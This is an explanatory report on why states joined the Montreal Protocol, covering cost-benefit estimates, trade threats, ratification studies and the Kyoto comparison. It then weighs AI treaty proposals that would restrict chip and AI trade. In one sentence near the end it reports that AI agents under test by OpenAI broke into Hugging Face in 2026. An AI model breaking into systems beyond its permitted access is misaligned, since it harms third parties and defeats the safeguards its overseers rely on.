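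The new rule does not by itself put the United States in breach of the treaty, which caps only national totals, and the AIM Act still reduces the American total. But the American limit falls from 60 to 30 per cent of the baseline in 2029, while supermarkets can keep installing equipment that needs the older gases. Stephen Yurek, head of the cooling equipment makers' trade association, warned in The Standard's *Trump eases curbs on planet-warming gases used in refrigerants* that demand would stay high while supply fell, and that prices would probably rise. Higher prices could lead companies to press for a larger supply, which the treaty would not allow.

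Eighteen states, Washington, D.C. and New York City sued over the rule in July, according to SEJ's *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer that the administration had praised, is also suing, but because it thinks the EPA should have weakened the rules further (McKenna, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, 2026).

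## Models and statistics on why states joined

Most parties ratified the Kigali Amendment long before its trade ban could affect them, so governments can have reasons other than lost trade for accepting limits. In the case of the original Protocol, some economists and lawyers argue that the largest CFC users stood to gain so much from their own cuts that they hardly needed a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett argues that the treaty itself changed what governments wanted to do, largely by threatening to cut off trade. The disagreement matters to anyone who hopes to copy the Protocol, because the same provisions may achieve little where the cuts would cost countries more than they gain.

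### What the United States expected to gain

The legal scholar Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains American support for the Protocol by its costs and benefits at home. He reproduces estimates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made in the 1980s, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | United States cuts alone | All parties carry out the Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 1,373 | 3,575 |
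| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

The benefits came from better health. Without controls, the agency expected ozone loss to cause more than 5 million American deaths from skin cancer and more than 25 million cases of cataracts by 2165. Halving CFC use would reduce these figures to about 200,000 deaths and 2 million cases of cataracts. The estimated benefits of acting alone were 65 times the costs, so even if the agency had greatly overestimated the benefits, they would still have exceeded the costs.

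The agency's projections of ozone loss also show why the United States wanted company:

| Projected loss of ozone | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States cuts alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| All parties carry out the Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% |

American cuts alone would have delayed the damage, but growing use elsewhere would eventually have caused nearly all of it. The United States accounted for slightly less than a third of world consumption in 1986, so halving its use would have reduced the world total by only about a sixth.

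These figures look more precise than they are. They depend on the dollar value assigned to each life saved and on a low discount rate, which counts deaths in the distant future almost as heavily as deaths today. Sunstein also gives rough worldwide figures for 1987 to 2060, building on a 1997 Canadian study, of about $1.1 trillion in benefits and $235 billion in costs. The EPA thus expected the United States to gain more by acting alone than these later figures show for all countries acting together. The EPA's much longer period probably explains much of the difference. Sunstein's argument requires only that the Protocol seemed a bargain, and he knows of no systematic analysis from the late 1980s that found it to be against American interests.

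The estimates seem to have influenced the decision. In 1987 the White House budget office resisted strict controls, while the EPA wanted them. The President's Council of Economic Advisers then concluded that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, whether it used the industry's cost figures or the EPA's. A senior official who took part called this a major break. The Senate had also voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for a prompt cut of at least half. American negotiators proposed a cut of 95 per cent, the European Community wanted only a freeze, and the 50 per cent cut was a compromise.

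This explanation fits Europe poorly. Europeans faced skin cancer too, yet their governments spent years opposing the cuts the United States wanted. Sunstein suggests that these governments may have misunderstood their own costs and benefits. He also describes the influence of Imperial Chemical Industries, a large British CFC producer, on the British government, which valued the company's export earnings. But a chemical company's interest is different from a country's, and an explanation that can use either one can account for almost any outcome. According to the editors' summary of a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, the lawyer Daniel Magraw criticised him for treating cost-benefit analysis as a reliable method and for playing down the differences between ozone depletion and climate change.

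Sunstein also exaggerates when he writes that the United States had essentially met the Protocol's requirements before the Protocol existed. The American baseline already reflected the reductions from the 1978 aerosol ban, so the country still had to halve its remaining CFC use.

He accepts that the costs and benefits were different for developing countries. Many of their governments did not expect the cuts to pay for themselves and wanted compensation. He adds that skin cancer caused by ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin, which may have made the benefits look smaller in some of these countries. National self-interest is therefore a much better explanation of why the United States led the negotiations than of why India joined.

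### Why American companies wanted other countries bound

American industry had already lost much of its aerosol business. Consumers more than halved their purchases of spray cans after scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, and the 1978 ban ended nearly all the remaining production for aerosols. In 1977 Congress had given the EPA power to regulate anything that might reasonably be expected to harm the ozone layer. More domestic limits seemed likely whether or not other countries acted.

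DeSombre argues that this prospect led American companies to support a treaty. They preferred rules that applied to everyone over strict domestic rules that their foreign competitors could ignore. DuPont said participation should be as broad as possible, because other manufacturers might otherwise move their production to countries outside the agreement.

Scholars disagree about how far DuPont had got with substitutes. According to Sunstein, industry changed its position in 1986, apparently because it had made significant progress on them. Some Europeans suspected at the time that American producers had developed substitutes in secret. DeSombre rejects this account, saying that DuPont stopped most of its research at the start of the 1980s and resumed it only in 1986, when negotiations for the Protocol were under way. If she is right, the prospect of regulation led to the substitutes, so they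 cannot explain why the United States wanted regulation.

Prices support her argument, since many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced and would have sold poorly without limits on CFCs. A treaty promised a larger market for them than a rule in one country. In 1988, a year after the Montreal meeting, DuPont and AT&T announced competitively priced substitutes for some uses, including electronics and food packaging.

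### Would countries have cut anyway?

If governments were only following their own interests, the treaty may have recorded cuts they would have made anyway. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested this idea on countries' cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s. They used a standard economic model of Nash behaviour, in which each country cuts as much as suits it, given what the others are doing. The model predicts that cuts will rise with national income, almost in a straight line.

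The data appeared to fit. The relationship was nearly linear once Murdoch and Sandler allowed for differences in how much countries seemed to value ozone, and linear once they also removed unusual cases. Countries with more political and civil freedom cut more. Latitude also seemed to matter, though the evidence was weaker. Their earlier working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, reported that income and two such measures of taste explained most of the variation in cuts.

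Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emission figures came from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, which had estimated them where it lacked measurements. These estimates overstated the cuts relative to countries' reports to UNEP, and the estimation method seems to have created a link between income and cuts. If a researcher fills gaps with figures that depend on income, for example, a later study will find that income matters. When Wagner repeated the analysis with UNEP's data, he rejected the straight-line relationship.

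Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, defended using the institute's figures instead of UNEP's. They argued that the institute's figures were the information governments had when they acted. They also suspected that large producers had stockpiled CFCs before switching to substitutes, which would distort the cuts in UNEP's figures. The point about stockpiles is reasonable. The first argument is weaker, because a government might rely on the institute's figures for other countries but would usually know more about its own industry.

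Even with perfect data, a pattern that fits self-interest would not rule out an effect of the treaty, because governments were negotiating throughout this period and companies could anticipate limits. Sunstein, who relies on the 1997 study, concedes that some countries may have cut early because they expected the Protocol to require it.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, reached the opposite conclusion to Murdoch and Sandler. They compared the path CFC emissions would have taken if each country had managed them for itself with the path under joint management, and concluded that the Protocol did more than formalize what states would have done anyway. Their method has its own weakness, because they had to construct the path without cooperation rather than observe it.

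### Barrett's trade threat

Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. A treaty has to require large cuts, get countries to join, and get them to comply. Solving one of these problems often makes another worse. If negotiators add penalties for breaking the rules, for example, governments may ask for weaker rules to avoid the penalties.

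He attributes the Protocol's success to the Fund combined with the ban on trade with nonparties. If enough countries belong to a treaty and refuse to trade with outsiders, each outsider does better by joining. If outsiders believe the threat of a ban, it can therefore bring every country into the treaty, and no trade is restricted in the end because no nonparties remain.

Outsiders have good reason to doubt such threats, because a trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it. Their exporters lose customers and their consumers lose suppliers. Suppose a ban would cost a treaty's members $10 million a year in lost trade and have no other effect. The members would be better off not carrying out the threat, and outsiders could work this out.

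Leakage can make the ban worth imposing. Suppose that without the ban, factories would move to the outsider and undo cuts worth $15 million a year to the members. Imposing the ban would then leave the members $5 million better off, so the outsider should expect them to do it. Companies such as DuPont would also lobby for the ban, because it protects them from rivals that move abroad. Barrett thinks the prospect of preventing leakage made the Protocol's trade threat credible.

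He compares it with a dispute over steel. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state both parties hoped to win in the 2004 presidential election. President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

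Barrett overstates when he writes that the Protocol's trade restrictions "have not been imposed". The parties never banned trade in goods made with CFCs, the threat that would have worried South Korea most, but the bans on trade in CFCs themselves took effect before dozens of countries had joined. Those bans may have restricted little trade, because the countries that stayed out longest were small and several larger ones joined just in time to avoid them.

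### A tipping point in numbers

The threat grows with the number of members, because each new member is one more country with which an outsider cannot trade. Suppose that joining costs a state 6, in whatever unit its government uses, and that staying out costs it 0.2 in lost trade for each member. The state's own cuts are too small to affect the ozone layer much, so it gets nearly the same protection whether it joins or not. It compares only the two costs:

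- With 20 members, staying out costs 20 × 0.2 = 4, so the state stays out.
- With 30 members, staying out costs 6, the same as joining.
- With 31 members, staying out costs 6.2, so the state joins.

If all states are alike, this point is a threshold. When a thirty-second state joins, the cost of staying out rises to 6.4, and the remaining states join too. Below the threshold, membership shrinks. With 20 members, for example, each would save money by leaving.

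This is why a treaty with a trade threat also needs a minimum number of members. If the treaty takes effect only when 32 states have ratified it, no government risks paying 6 to belong to a treaty with too few members to attract others. The Protocol's own rule for entry into force counted consumption as well as states, and the size of the members matters more than their number to an outsider worried about its markets.

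Now suppose that a fund pays 4 of the 6. Joining costs the state only 2, and it joins once there are more than 10 members, because 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10. The effect of combining the two devices is clearest when there are already 20 members:

| Device | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Does the state join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 0 | No |
| Trade ban only | 6 | 4 | No |
| Fund only | 2 | 0 | No |
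| Both | 2 | 4 | Yes |

Neither the ban nor the fund would bring in any new states on its own, but together they bring in all of them. The ban also reduces the payment needed from the full 6 to just over 2 when the treaty has 20 members, and to nothing when it has 31. The payments matter most early, when the treaty is small and the threat of a ban is weak.

Countries with large home markets lose less when others refuse to trade with them. If such a country loses only 0.05 per member by staying out, the ban alone brings it in only once there are more than 120 members. If the fund pays it 4, the threshold falls to 40. The Protocol had roughly sixty parties when the London meeting opened in 1990, which in this example is enough with the fund but far too few without it. The numbers are invented, but they show how China and India could reasonably hold out for money while a country that depended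 on exports gave in to the threat of a ban.

The example leaves out that governments respond to the membership they expect as well as to current membership. A state has a reason to wait if it expects a fund to be created later, and to join at once if it expects everyone else to join.

### Evidence from ratification dates

If Barrett is right, each ratification should make the next one more likely. It should make the next one less likely if free riding was the main force, because a government has less reason to join when others are already protecting the ozone layer.

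Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, designed tests of whether one government's decision to ratify the Protocol depended on another's. They used a correlated probit model, which allows for this dependence while estimating how a country's characteristics change the probability that it ratifies. They rejected free riding as an explanation. This result fits the trade threat, which penalizes relying on other countries' efforts. But it also fits Sunstein's view, because a government that gains from its own cuts has no reason to free ride.

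Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, studied when governments joined the Protocol. In his model, each government decides in every period whether to take part, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. Other countries' decisions can hasten or delay a government's decision to join. He estimated the direction and size of this influence from the dates on which countries ratified the Protocol, and did the same for European trade agreements and German investment treaties. He then changed parts of the model to see which mechanisms could produce it.

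Ratification dates alone are difficult to interpret. If ten governments ratify within a few months of each other, they may be following one another or all responding to the same news about the ozone hole. The model can separate these explanations only with an assumption about how the benefits of membership grew. Even strong evidence that ratifications encouraged one another would not show that trade was the reason, because governments also copy their neighbours and substitutes get cheaper as more countries need them.

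Lundberg and colleagues tested the influence of trade more directly, using trade agreements outside the Protocol. They counted how many regional trade agreements each country belonged to in each year, and how many clauses in them required action on ozone-depleting chemicals or compliance with the Protocol. They then estimated how these numbers changed the chance that a country that had not yet ratified an amendment would do so that year. The ranges come from two statistical models:

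| Amendment | Increase for each trade agreement | Further increase for each ozone clause |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8–48% | 16–77% |

On these estimates, a country with a 10 per cent chance of ratifying the London Amendment in a given year would have a chance of about 14 per cent after one more trade agreement. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that governments ratified sooner because they did not want the Protocol's trade rules to endanger their gains from freer trade.

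The estimates vary widely from model to model. The researchers' preferred model controls for lasting differences between countries and for anything that affected all countries in the same year, but it cannot control for everything that changed within one country. For example, a new government that wants closer ties with other countries might sign a trade agreement and ratify a backlog of treaties in the same year, without either causing the other.

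The study also provides little evidence on why countries joined the Protocol itself. Lundberg and colleagues left out the 1987 treaty because most countries had joined it before trade agreements began to include ozone clauses. The first such clauses took effect in 1994, so even for the London Amendment they could influence only the countries that ratified late.

Their figures on delays suggest that the Protocol's own trade ban worked slowly. Developing countries took an average of 7.8 years to ratify the London Amendment, although the ban on trade in the chemicals it covered began about three years after the parties adopted the amendment. Many of these countries probably used so little methyl chloroform or carbon tetrachloride that losing the supply hardly mattered to them.

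### Why nobody can separate the devices

The effect of the trade ban is hard to measure because the Protocol offers hardly any comparisons between countries that faced the ban and similar countries that did not. The ban on imports from nonparties was less than six months old when the London meeting created the Fund, widened the export ban and agreed to phase out CFCs. During the same few years, scientists established that CFCs caused the ozone hole and companies began to sell substitutes. A country that joined in 1991 therefore had all of these reasons to join.

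Comparing countries helps only a little in separating the effects of the devices. Developed countries faced the trade ban and could not get money from the Fund, but they were also richer and had more to fear from skin cancer. Countries with their own CFC factories had less to fear from an export ban than those without, but they also tended to be larger and to have more bargaining power. The devices may also have had no separate effects to measure. In the 20-member example, neither the ban nor the fund achieves anything alone, so it would make no sense to divide the credit between them.

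### The comparison with Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases, and Barrett and Sunstein both use it to test their explanations. Barrett compares the two treaties' provisions:

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Production and consumption | Emissions within each country |
| Developing countries | Later limits, leading to the same end | No limits |
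| How long the first limits last | Permanently | 2008–12 |
| Help for developing countries | A fund for agreed extra costs | Credits for individual projects |
| Trade with nonparties | Banned in the controlled chemicals | Not restricted |

The Kyoto Protocol called for developed countries to cut emissions by an average of only about 5 per cent, but it still failed to get all of them to join and comply. The United States refused to ratify it. Canada ratified but did little, and by 2005 its emissions exceeded its target by about 30 per cent of its 1990 emissions. Russia's emissions had fallen so far with its economy that it could comply without doing anything and had spare permits to sell.

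The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target depended on the cooperation of the country being penalized. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an additional 130 tonnes in the next period. But its limit for that period required its consent, so it could ask for one high enough to cancel the penalty. It could also miss the next target and carry the penalty forward again.

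Sunstein puts less weight on the treaty's design. Leading analyses suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than it would gain, and in 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against such a treaty. The same comparison of costs and benefits explains why European governments urged caution about restricting CFCs but later led on climate, while the United States did the reverse. A lasting concern for the environment on one side cannot easily account for both cases.

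Barrett agrees with Sunstein that cutting CFCs offered a better return than cutting greenhouse gases, and Sunstein says that his conclusions greatly overlap with Barrett's. They differ mainly over what a better design could achieve. Stronger penalties might have saved Kyoto if it failed because it had no way to enforce participation. But if it failed because the United States expected to lose more than it gained from the cuts, a trade threat would have had to be large enough to outweigh the whole net loss.

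Barrett himself doubts that such a threat would work. Almost every product takes energy to make, so a trade measure meant to stop leakage would have to depend on how each product was made. Two identical goods from the same country can cause very different emissions, depending on where their factories get electricity. The ozone treaty's experts had already advised against banning goods made with CFCs, though that would have been much simpler.

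Governments could avoid these calculations by threatening a broad ban on trade with any country that stayed out. But the more severe the ban, the more it costs the countries imposing it, and the less other countries believe the threat. Barrett also asks who would have the right to decide what each country owes and how heavily to punish it. A country that thought the treaty unfair might retaliate and start a trade war. The penalty would also have to apply to members that broke the rules, or a government could escape it by joining and then doing nothing.

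He recommends dividing the problem into separate agreements for particular gases and industries, each with suitable enforcement. In 2008 he suggested that three groups of industrial gases, including HFCs, would do better under an agreement modelled on the Montreal Protocol. In 2016 governments did much the same for HFCs in Kigali. They have not found a similar arrangement for carbon dioxide, which comes from far more sources.

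### Was ozone an easy problem?

DeSombre calls the Protocol "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular", and gives several reasons why other problems will be harder to solve. Scientists resolved their uncertainty about ozone faster than they are likely to on comparable questions. The chemicals were man-made and had a limited range of uses. The companies that made them were also the main inventors of their replacements, which they could sell once the originals were banned. Barrett makes the same point about the companies and calls the starting conditions unusually favourable.

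An oil company facing limits on carbon dioxide is in a worse position than DuPont was, because it has no particular advantage in making solar panels. It can expect to lose its business to other companies, so it has a strong reason to oppose the limits.

But DeSombre warns against assuming that the problem was easy at the time. When negotiations began, nobody had observed chemicals destroying the ozone layer or any resulting harm to people. Some favourable conditions, such as the small number of producers, existed from the start, but others, including cheap substitutes, appeared after governments had committed to limits.

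## AI treaty proposals with trade restrictions, and whether AI resembles ozone

Several research groups have proposed agreements on artificial intelligence that would restrict trade with countries that don't join, as the Montreal Protocol did. Two proposals give enough detail for a close comparison. One would ban imports of goods made using AI from a badly regulated country. The other would cut off sales of AI chips to countries that refuse limits on AI.

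Both proposals concern the most advanced general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI. A company makes such a system, or *model*, by training it on huge amounts of data. Training can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, while running the finished model takes far fewer. Researchers measure training by the number of calculations involved. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-R1 is an *open* model, which anyone can download and run. The developer of a *closed* model keeps it on computers it controls and sells access.

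### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies. To qualify, a state might have to license:

- models trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations
- the companies that train them
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

Certified states would ban imports of any goods whose supply chain involved AI from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to export chips and models to uncertified states. The system would not cover military AI.

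The idea comes largely from aviation. The UN's civil aviation organisation audits how well states oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. Trager and colleagues point out that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft probably explain much of this improvement. Countries can also bar an airline more easily than a piece of software.

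They leave open whether the organisation would be a UN body, an independent non-profit or a partnership with companies. They suggest reserving some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries. Each member would enforce the trade restrictions through its own laws, and the organisation could make those laws a condition of certification. A government that kept trading with outsiders would then risk its own market access. The weakness is that if one large market left, others might follow.

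This system would treat members more strictly than the ozone treaty does. A certified state that stopped enforcing the standards could lose its certification and therefore its trade, whereas the ozone parties kept trading with Russia for years after it missed its deadline. Outsiders would get better terms, because trade would depend on whether a state meets the standards. The ozone treaty lets nonparties that comply with its rules trade only by exemption, under paragraph 8 of Article 4.

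A state that joined late would have to meet the same standards as everyone else. If that state had few experts, the organisation would monitor its companies on request and help it set up a regulator. The proposal includes no grace period for poorer countries and no fund for their other costs. It does provide for adjustment, since the organisation would regularly revise its standards and states would have to meet the revised ones. The proposal leaves governments to negotiate the procedure for agreeing on standards.

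### Selling chips only to parties

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A new agency would monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

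The draft has different trade rules for chips and for the machines that make them:

| Goods | Sales between parties | Sales to nonparties |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Judged case by case | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Only if the agency authorises them |

The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter than those for chips because an AI chip lasts only a few years, while a factory can make chips for much longer. Under looser rules, a state could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave. The ozone treaty was much less strict about technology, since its parties only promised to discourage exports of CFC technology.

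The threat in the last row of the table could be the strongest. The draft defines an "advanced" chip as any chip made with manufacturing technology that was new around 2011 or later, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. It is unclear whether the trade rules cover chips inside finished goods. If they do, a nonparty might struggle to buy ordinary electronics.

The agency's 15-member Executive Council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. It would decide most matters by majority, and no member would have a veto.

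A country that joined late would face the full limits immediately. In return, it could buy chips and own large groups of them, which only parties may do. Unlike the ozone treaty, the draft does not exempt nonparties that comply, but its rule that the agency "normally" refuses sales leaves some room for exceptions.

The proposed treaty also covers far more than trade. If a state, party or not, seems about to build superintelligence, other parties may sabotage, seize or bomb its facilities, normally after trying sanctions. A party that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender its large groups of chips or make them unusable. A government deciding whether to join would probably worry more about these provisions than about lost trade.

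The draft treaty has no grace period and no fund like the Multilateral Fund. Members' contributions would pay for the agency, and donations could support safety research and help members use safe AI. The agency could tighten the limits much faster than the Montreal Protocol's parties can tighten theirs.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a similar agreement led by the United States and China, which would at first be the only members of its governing council. The coalition would first act against outsiders by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to them. The researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

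### Proposals from 2026

Much of the newer work focuses more on how governments could check compliance than on why they would join. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on the agreement by Scher and colleagues and proposes tracking chip production so that only monitored data centres receive new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce such rules, but excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems from its scope. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on frontier AI.

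*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more sceptical. It reviews earlier proposals, including one for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. All of them depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a company has followed the training rules.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr focus more on incentives. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union to jointly require AI companies to pass safety tests and independent audits before selling in their combined markets. Trager and colleagues would judge whole countries instead of individual companies.

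### Advocates and sceptics of the comparison

The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) shows how far advocates stretch the ozone comparison. It recommends the Protocol's mix of rewards and penalties for holding states accountable online. But it notes that, by one count, only 15 companies made ozone-depleting substances, and cyberattacks have no comparably small group of suppliers.

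*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the Protocol as a partial model for AI governance. It attributes the Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and financial help, and suggests that countries could, for example, cooperate on AI safety research and compensate those that safety rules put at a disadvantage. But AI changes faster, involves more kinds of actors and gives competitors more immediate advantages.

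### Is there a substitute for frontier AI?

People who bought CFCs wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and other chemicals could provide both. Whether AI has a substitute depends on what a treaty restricts. If the treaty requires safety tests, a tested model can replace an untested one. The tested model may reach the market later and refuse some requests, but it does most of the same tasks. Companies that are good at safety might gain from the rule, as DuPont hoped to gain from selling CFC substitutes.

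A ban on larger training runs would be harder to adapt to than the phase-out of CFCs. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's models and would exempt safe systems built for one purpose, such as self-driving cars. That may be enough for many users, but a company that trains a more powerful model is selling the extra capability, which a weaker model cannot replace. The researchers accept that their agreement would give up real benefits and impose costs on industry. It would therefore lack a supportive commercial lobby like the CFC producers.

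### What a country gains by holding back alone

The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country followed, but Scher and colleagues think an American pause on AI might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

If the United States alone had cut CFCs, that would also mainly have bought time, but at a low cost. A six-month pause in AI would end the United States' lead and achieve little unless researchers used the time to make AI safer.

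The best argument for restraint is that a country may be the first one harmed by its own AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, another American company, which hosts AI models. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, the UN's scientific panel on AI said this showed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. A government that wants to prevent such accidents at home has reason to require better testing whatever other countries do. The argument is weaker for stopping frontier development altogether, because a rival could still build the dangerous system.

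Experts also disagree about the size of the danger. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpassed people at every task. Most respondents thought the chance was lower. President Trump has called the broader alarm about AI a "hoax". Uncertainty does not rule out a treaty, however, and the ozone negotiations went ahead despite it.

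### A few chip suppliers and countless copies

On this point AI chips compare well with CFCs. Notes on the draft treaty, also published by If Anyone Builds It, describe the supply chain:

- Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips.
- TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors.
- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features.
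- Two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need.

A treaty could hardly work without the governments that control these companies. If they joined, the parties would have more leverage over nonparties than the Montreal Protocol's parties had. China and India could make their own CFCs, so losing imports did not worry them, but few countries could make their own advanced AI chips within a decade. A chip ban could therefore limit what nonparties can do, even if it never persuades them to join.

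Models are the opposite case, because copying one costs almost nothing. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that open Chinese models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. No government can recall them. Old refrigerators also keep leaking CFCs after a ban, but they can't be copied as models can. *The Closing Window* accepts that if a catastrophically dangerous system already existed, governments would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them, down to small groups of chips.

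### What customs officers could find

Customs officers can recognise an AI chip by its unusually large memory and specialised circuits, and the agency in the draft treaty would track each chip from the factory. Smuggling would still be tempting, since a single H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. A chip ban resembles the ozone treaty's ban on trade in the chemicals themselves, which could be enforced but did not prevent all smuggling.

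CFC users needed a steady supply, while a country that already has AI chips can keep using them for several years. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find existing chips as well as track new ones. Unlike CFCs, chips can also be used from abroad, so a nonparty could rent time over the internet on chips in a member country. The draft treaty would allow this at first, because inspectors would be watching those chips, but its notes suggest that parties could end such access later.

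A ban on goods made with AI would be hard to enforce because inspecting a product doesn't show how it was made. A car whose engineers used an unapproved model looks the same as any other car. The ozone parties dropped their "made with" clause in 1993 because of the same problem. Trager and colleagues discuss tracking systems like those for sustainable timber, in which each company in the supply chain keeps records. Their plan has an advantage over the ozone clause, because an importer would mainly need to know which country the AI came from.

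Open models undermine that advantage. An engineer in a certified country can download a model trained in an uncertified country and use it to design a car. The car would break the rule even though it came from a certified country, and an inspector would be unlikely to find out. To enforce the rule, certified states would have to police their own engineers as well as foreign ones.

The import ban makes more sense for AI services sold directly to customers, such as a chatbot or a programming assistant, because a regulator can identify the seller and reach its contracts and income. LaForge and Orr's plan would also work best for these services. It would not catch every user of a foreign open model, but it could give large companies a reason to accept testing.

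AI rules might face fewer problems under trade law than the ozone treaty did. Trager and colleagues point to exceptions for health and safety, and a separate one for measures that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security. Rules based on an international standard are also easier to defend. But Trager and colleagues claim only that these exceptions arguably cover how a product was made, so a ban on ordinary goods designed with AI could still be challenged.

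### Could one country undo the treaty?

The last states outside the ozone treaty hardly mattered because they used so little of the ozone-depleting chemicals. The notes to the draft AI treaty compare a single superintelligence built by a nonparty with a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, a treaty could include 99 per cent of the world and still fail. Trade restrictions that persuade most countries to join and slow down the rest would then not be enough, so the draft allows military action.

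But many harms from AI add up gradually. Fraud, cyberattacks and biased decisions become less common if fewer developers are careless, even if some countries stay out of a treaty. A treaty aimed at these harms could tolerate a few nonparties, as the Montreal Protocol did. A country with no access to advanced chips would also struggle to build a frontier model on its own. That may not last, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation.

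### Who depends on whose market

South Korea probably joined the ozone treaty partly because it sold so much to countries already in it. A coalition that included both the United States and China would have similar power over almost every other country. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join such a coalition, first out of shared concern about the danger and then to gain access to AI or, if necessary, because of sanctions. With each new member, the remaining states would lose more by staying out.

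Without China, the coalition would look more like the ozone treaty before China and India joined. China has a huge home market, its own frontier models and a government determined to make chips domestically. An American-led ban would hurt China but might not persuade it to join.

LaForge and Orr's coalition has a different difficulty because its members would need AI from outsiders, mostly American and Chinese companies, whereas under the ozone treaty outsiders needed the members' chemicals. Excluding that AI would hurt the members' own businesses, and the AI companies know this. The threat of exclusion might still work because the coalition's demand is modest, and a company might well prefer paying for an audit to losing Europe, India and Japan.

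### A ten-year delay for AI

The ozone treaty's ten-year grace period was tolerable because most developing countries used few CFCs and needed years to build up their use. AI develops much faster. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, which is one-thirtieth of the grace period. If a country with a grace period let developers train and publish models that were illegal elsewhere, people in the rest of the world could download them.

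The lag might grow if the leaders stopped, since the developers of open models learn a good deal from closed ones. But training also keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen to a third each year. If that continued, a small group of 16 H100s, running at half its maximum speed, could match a run of 10²⁴ calculations in less and less time:

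| Years after the treaty starts | Calculations needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2 days |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 36 minutes |

The trend may not last that long, and both the draft treaty and the agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research to stop it. Without such restrictions, a country that joined after ten years would be accepting limits that had lost most of their effect.

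Most developing countries would gain little from such a delay, because they have no companies training frontier models. Giving a delay to the few that might attract such companies would be dangerous. A short delay for paperwork would be better. The draft treaty gives parties 120 days after it takes effect to register their large groups of chips, and a poor country with few inspectors could safely have longer if it owned few chips. A ceiling on the number of chips during the delay would help if it were tighter than the CFC ceiling, which never restrained China.

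### What a fund would pay for

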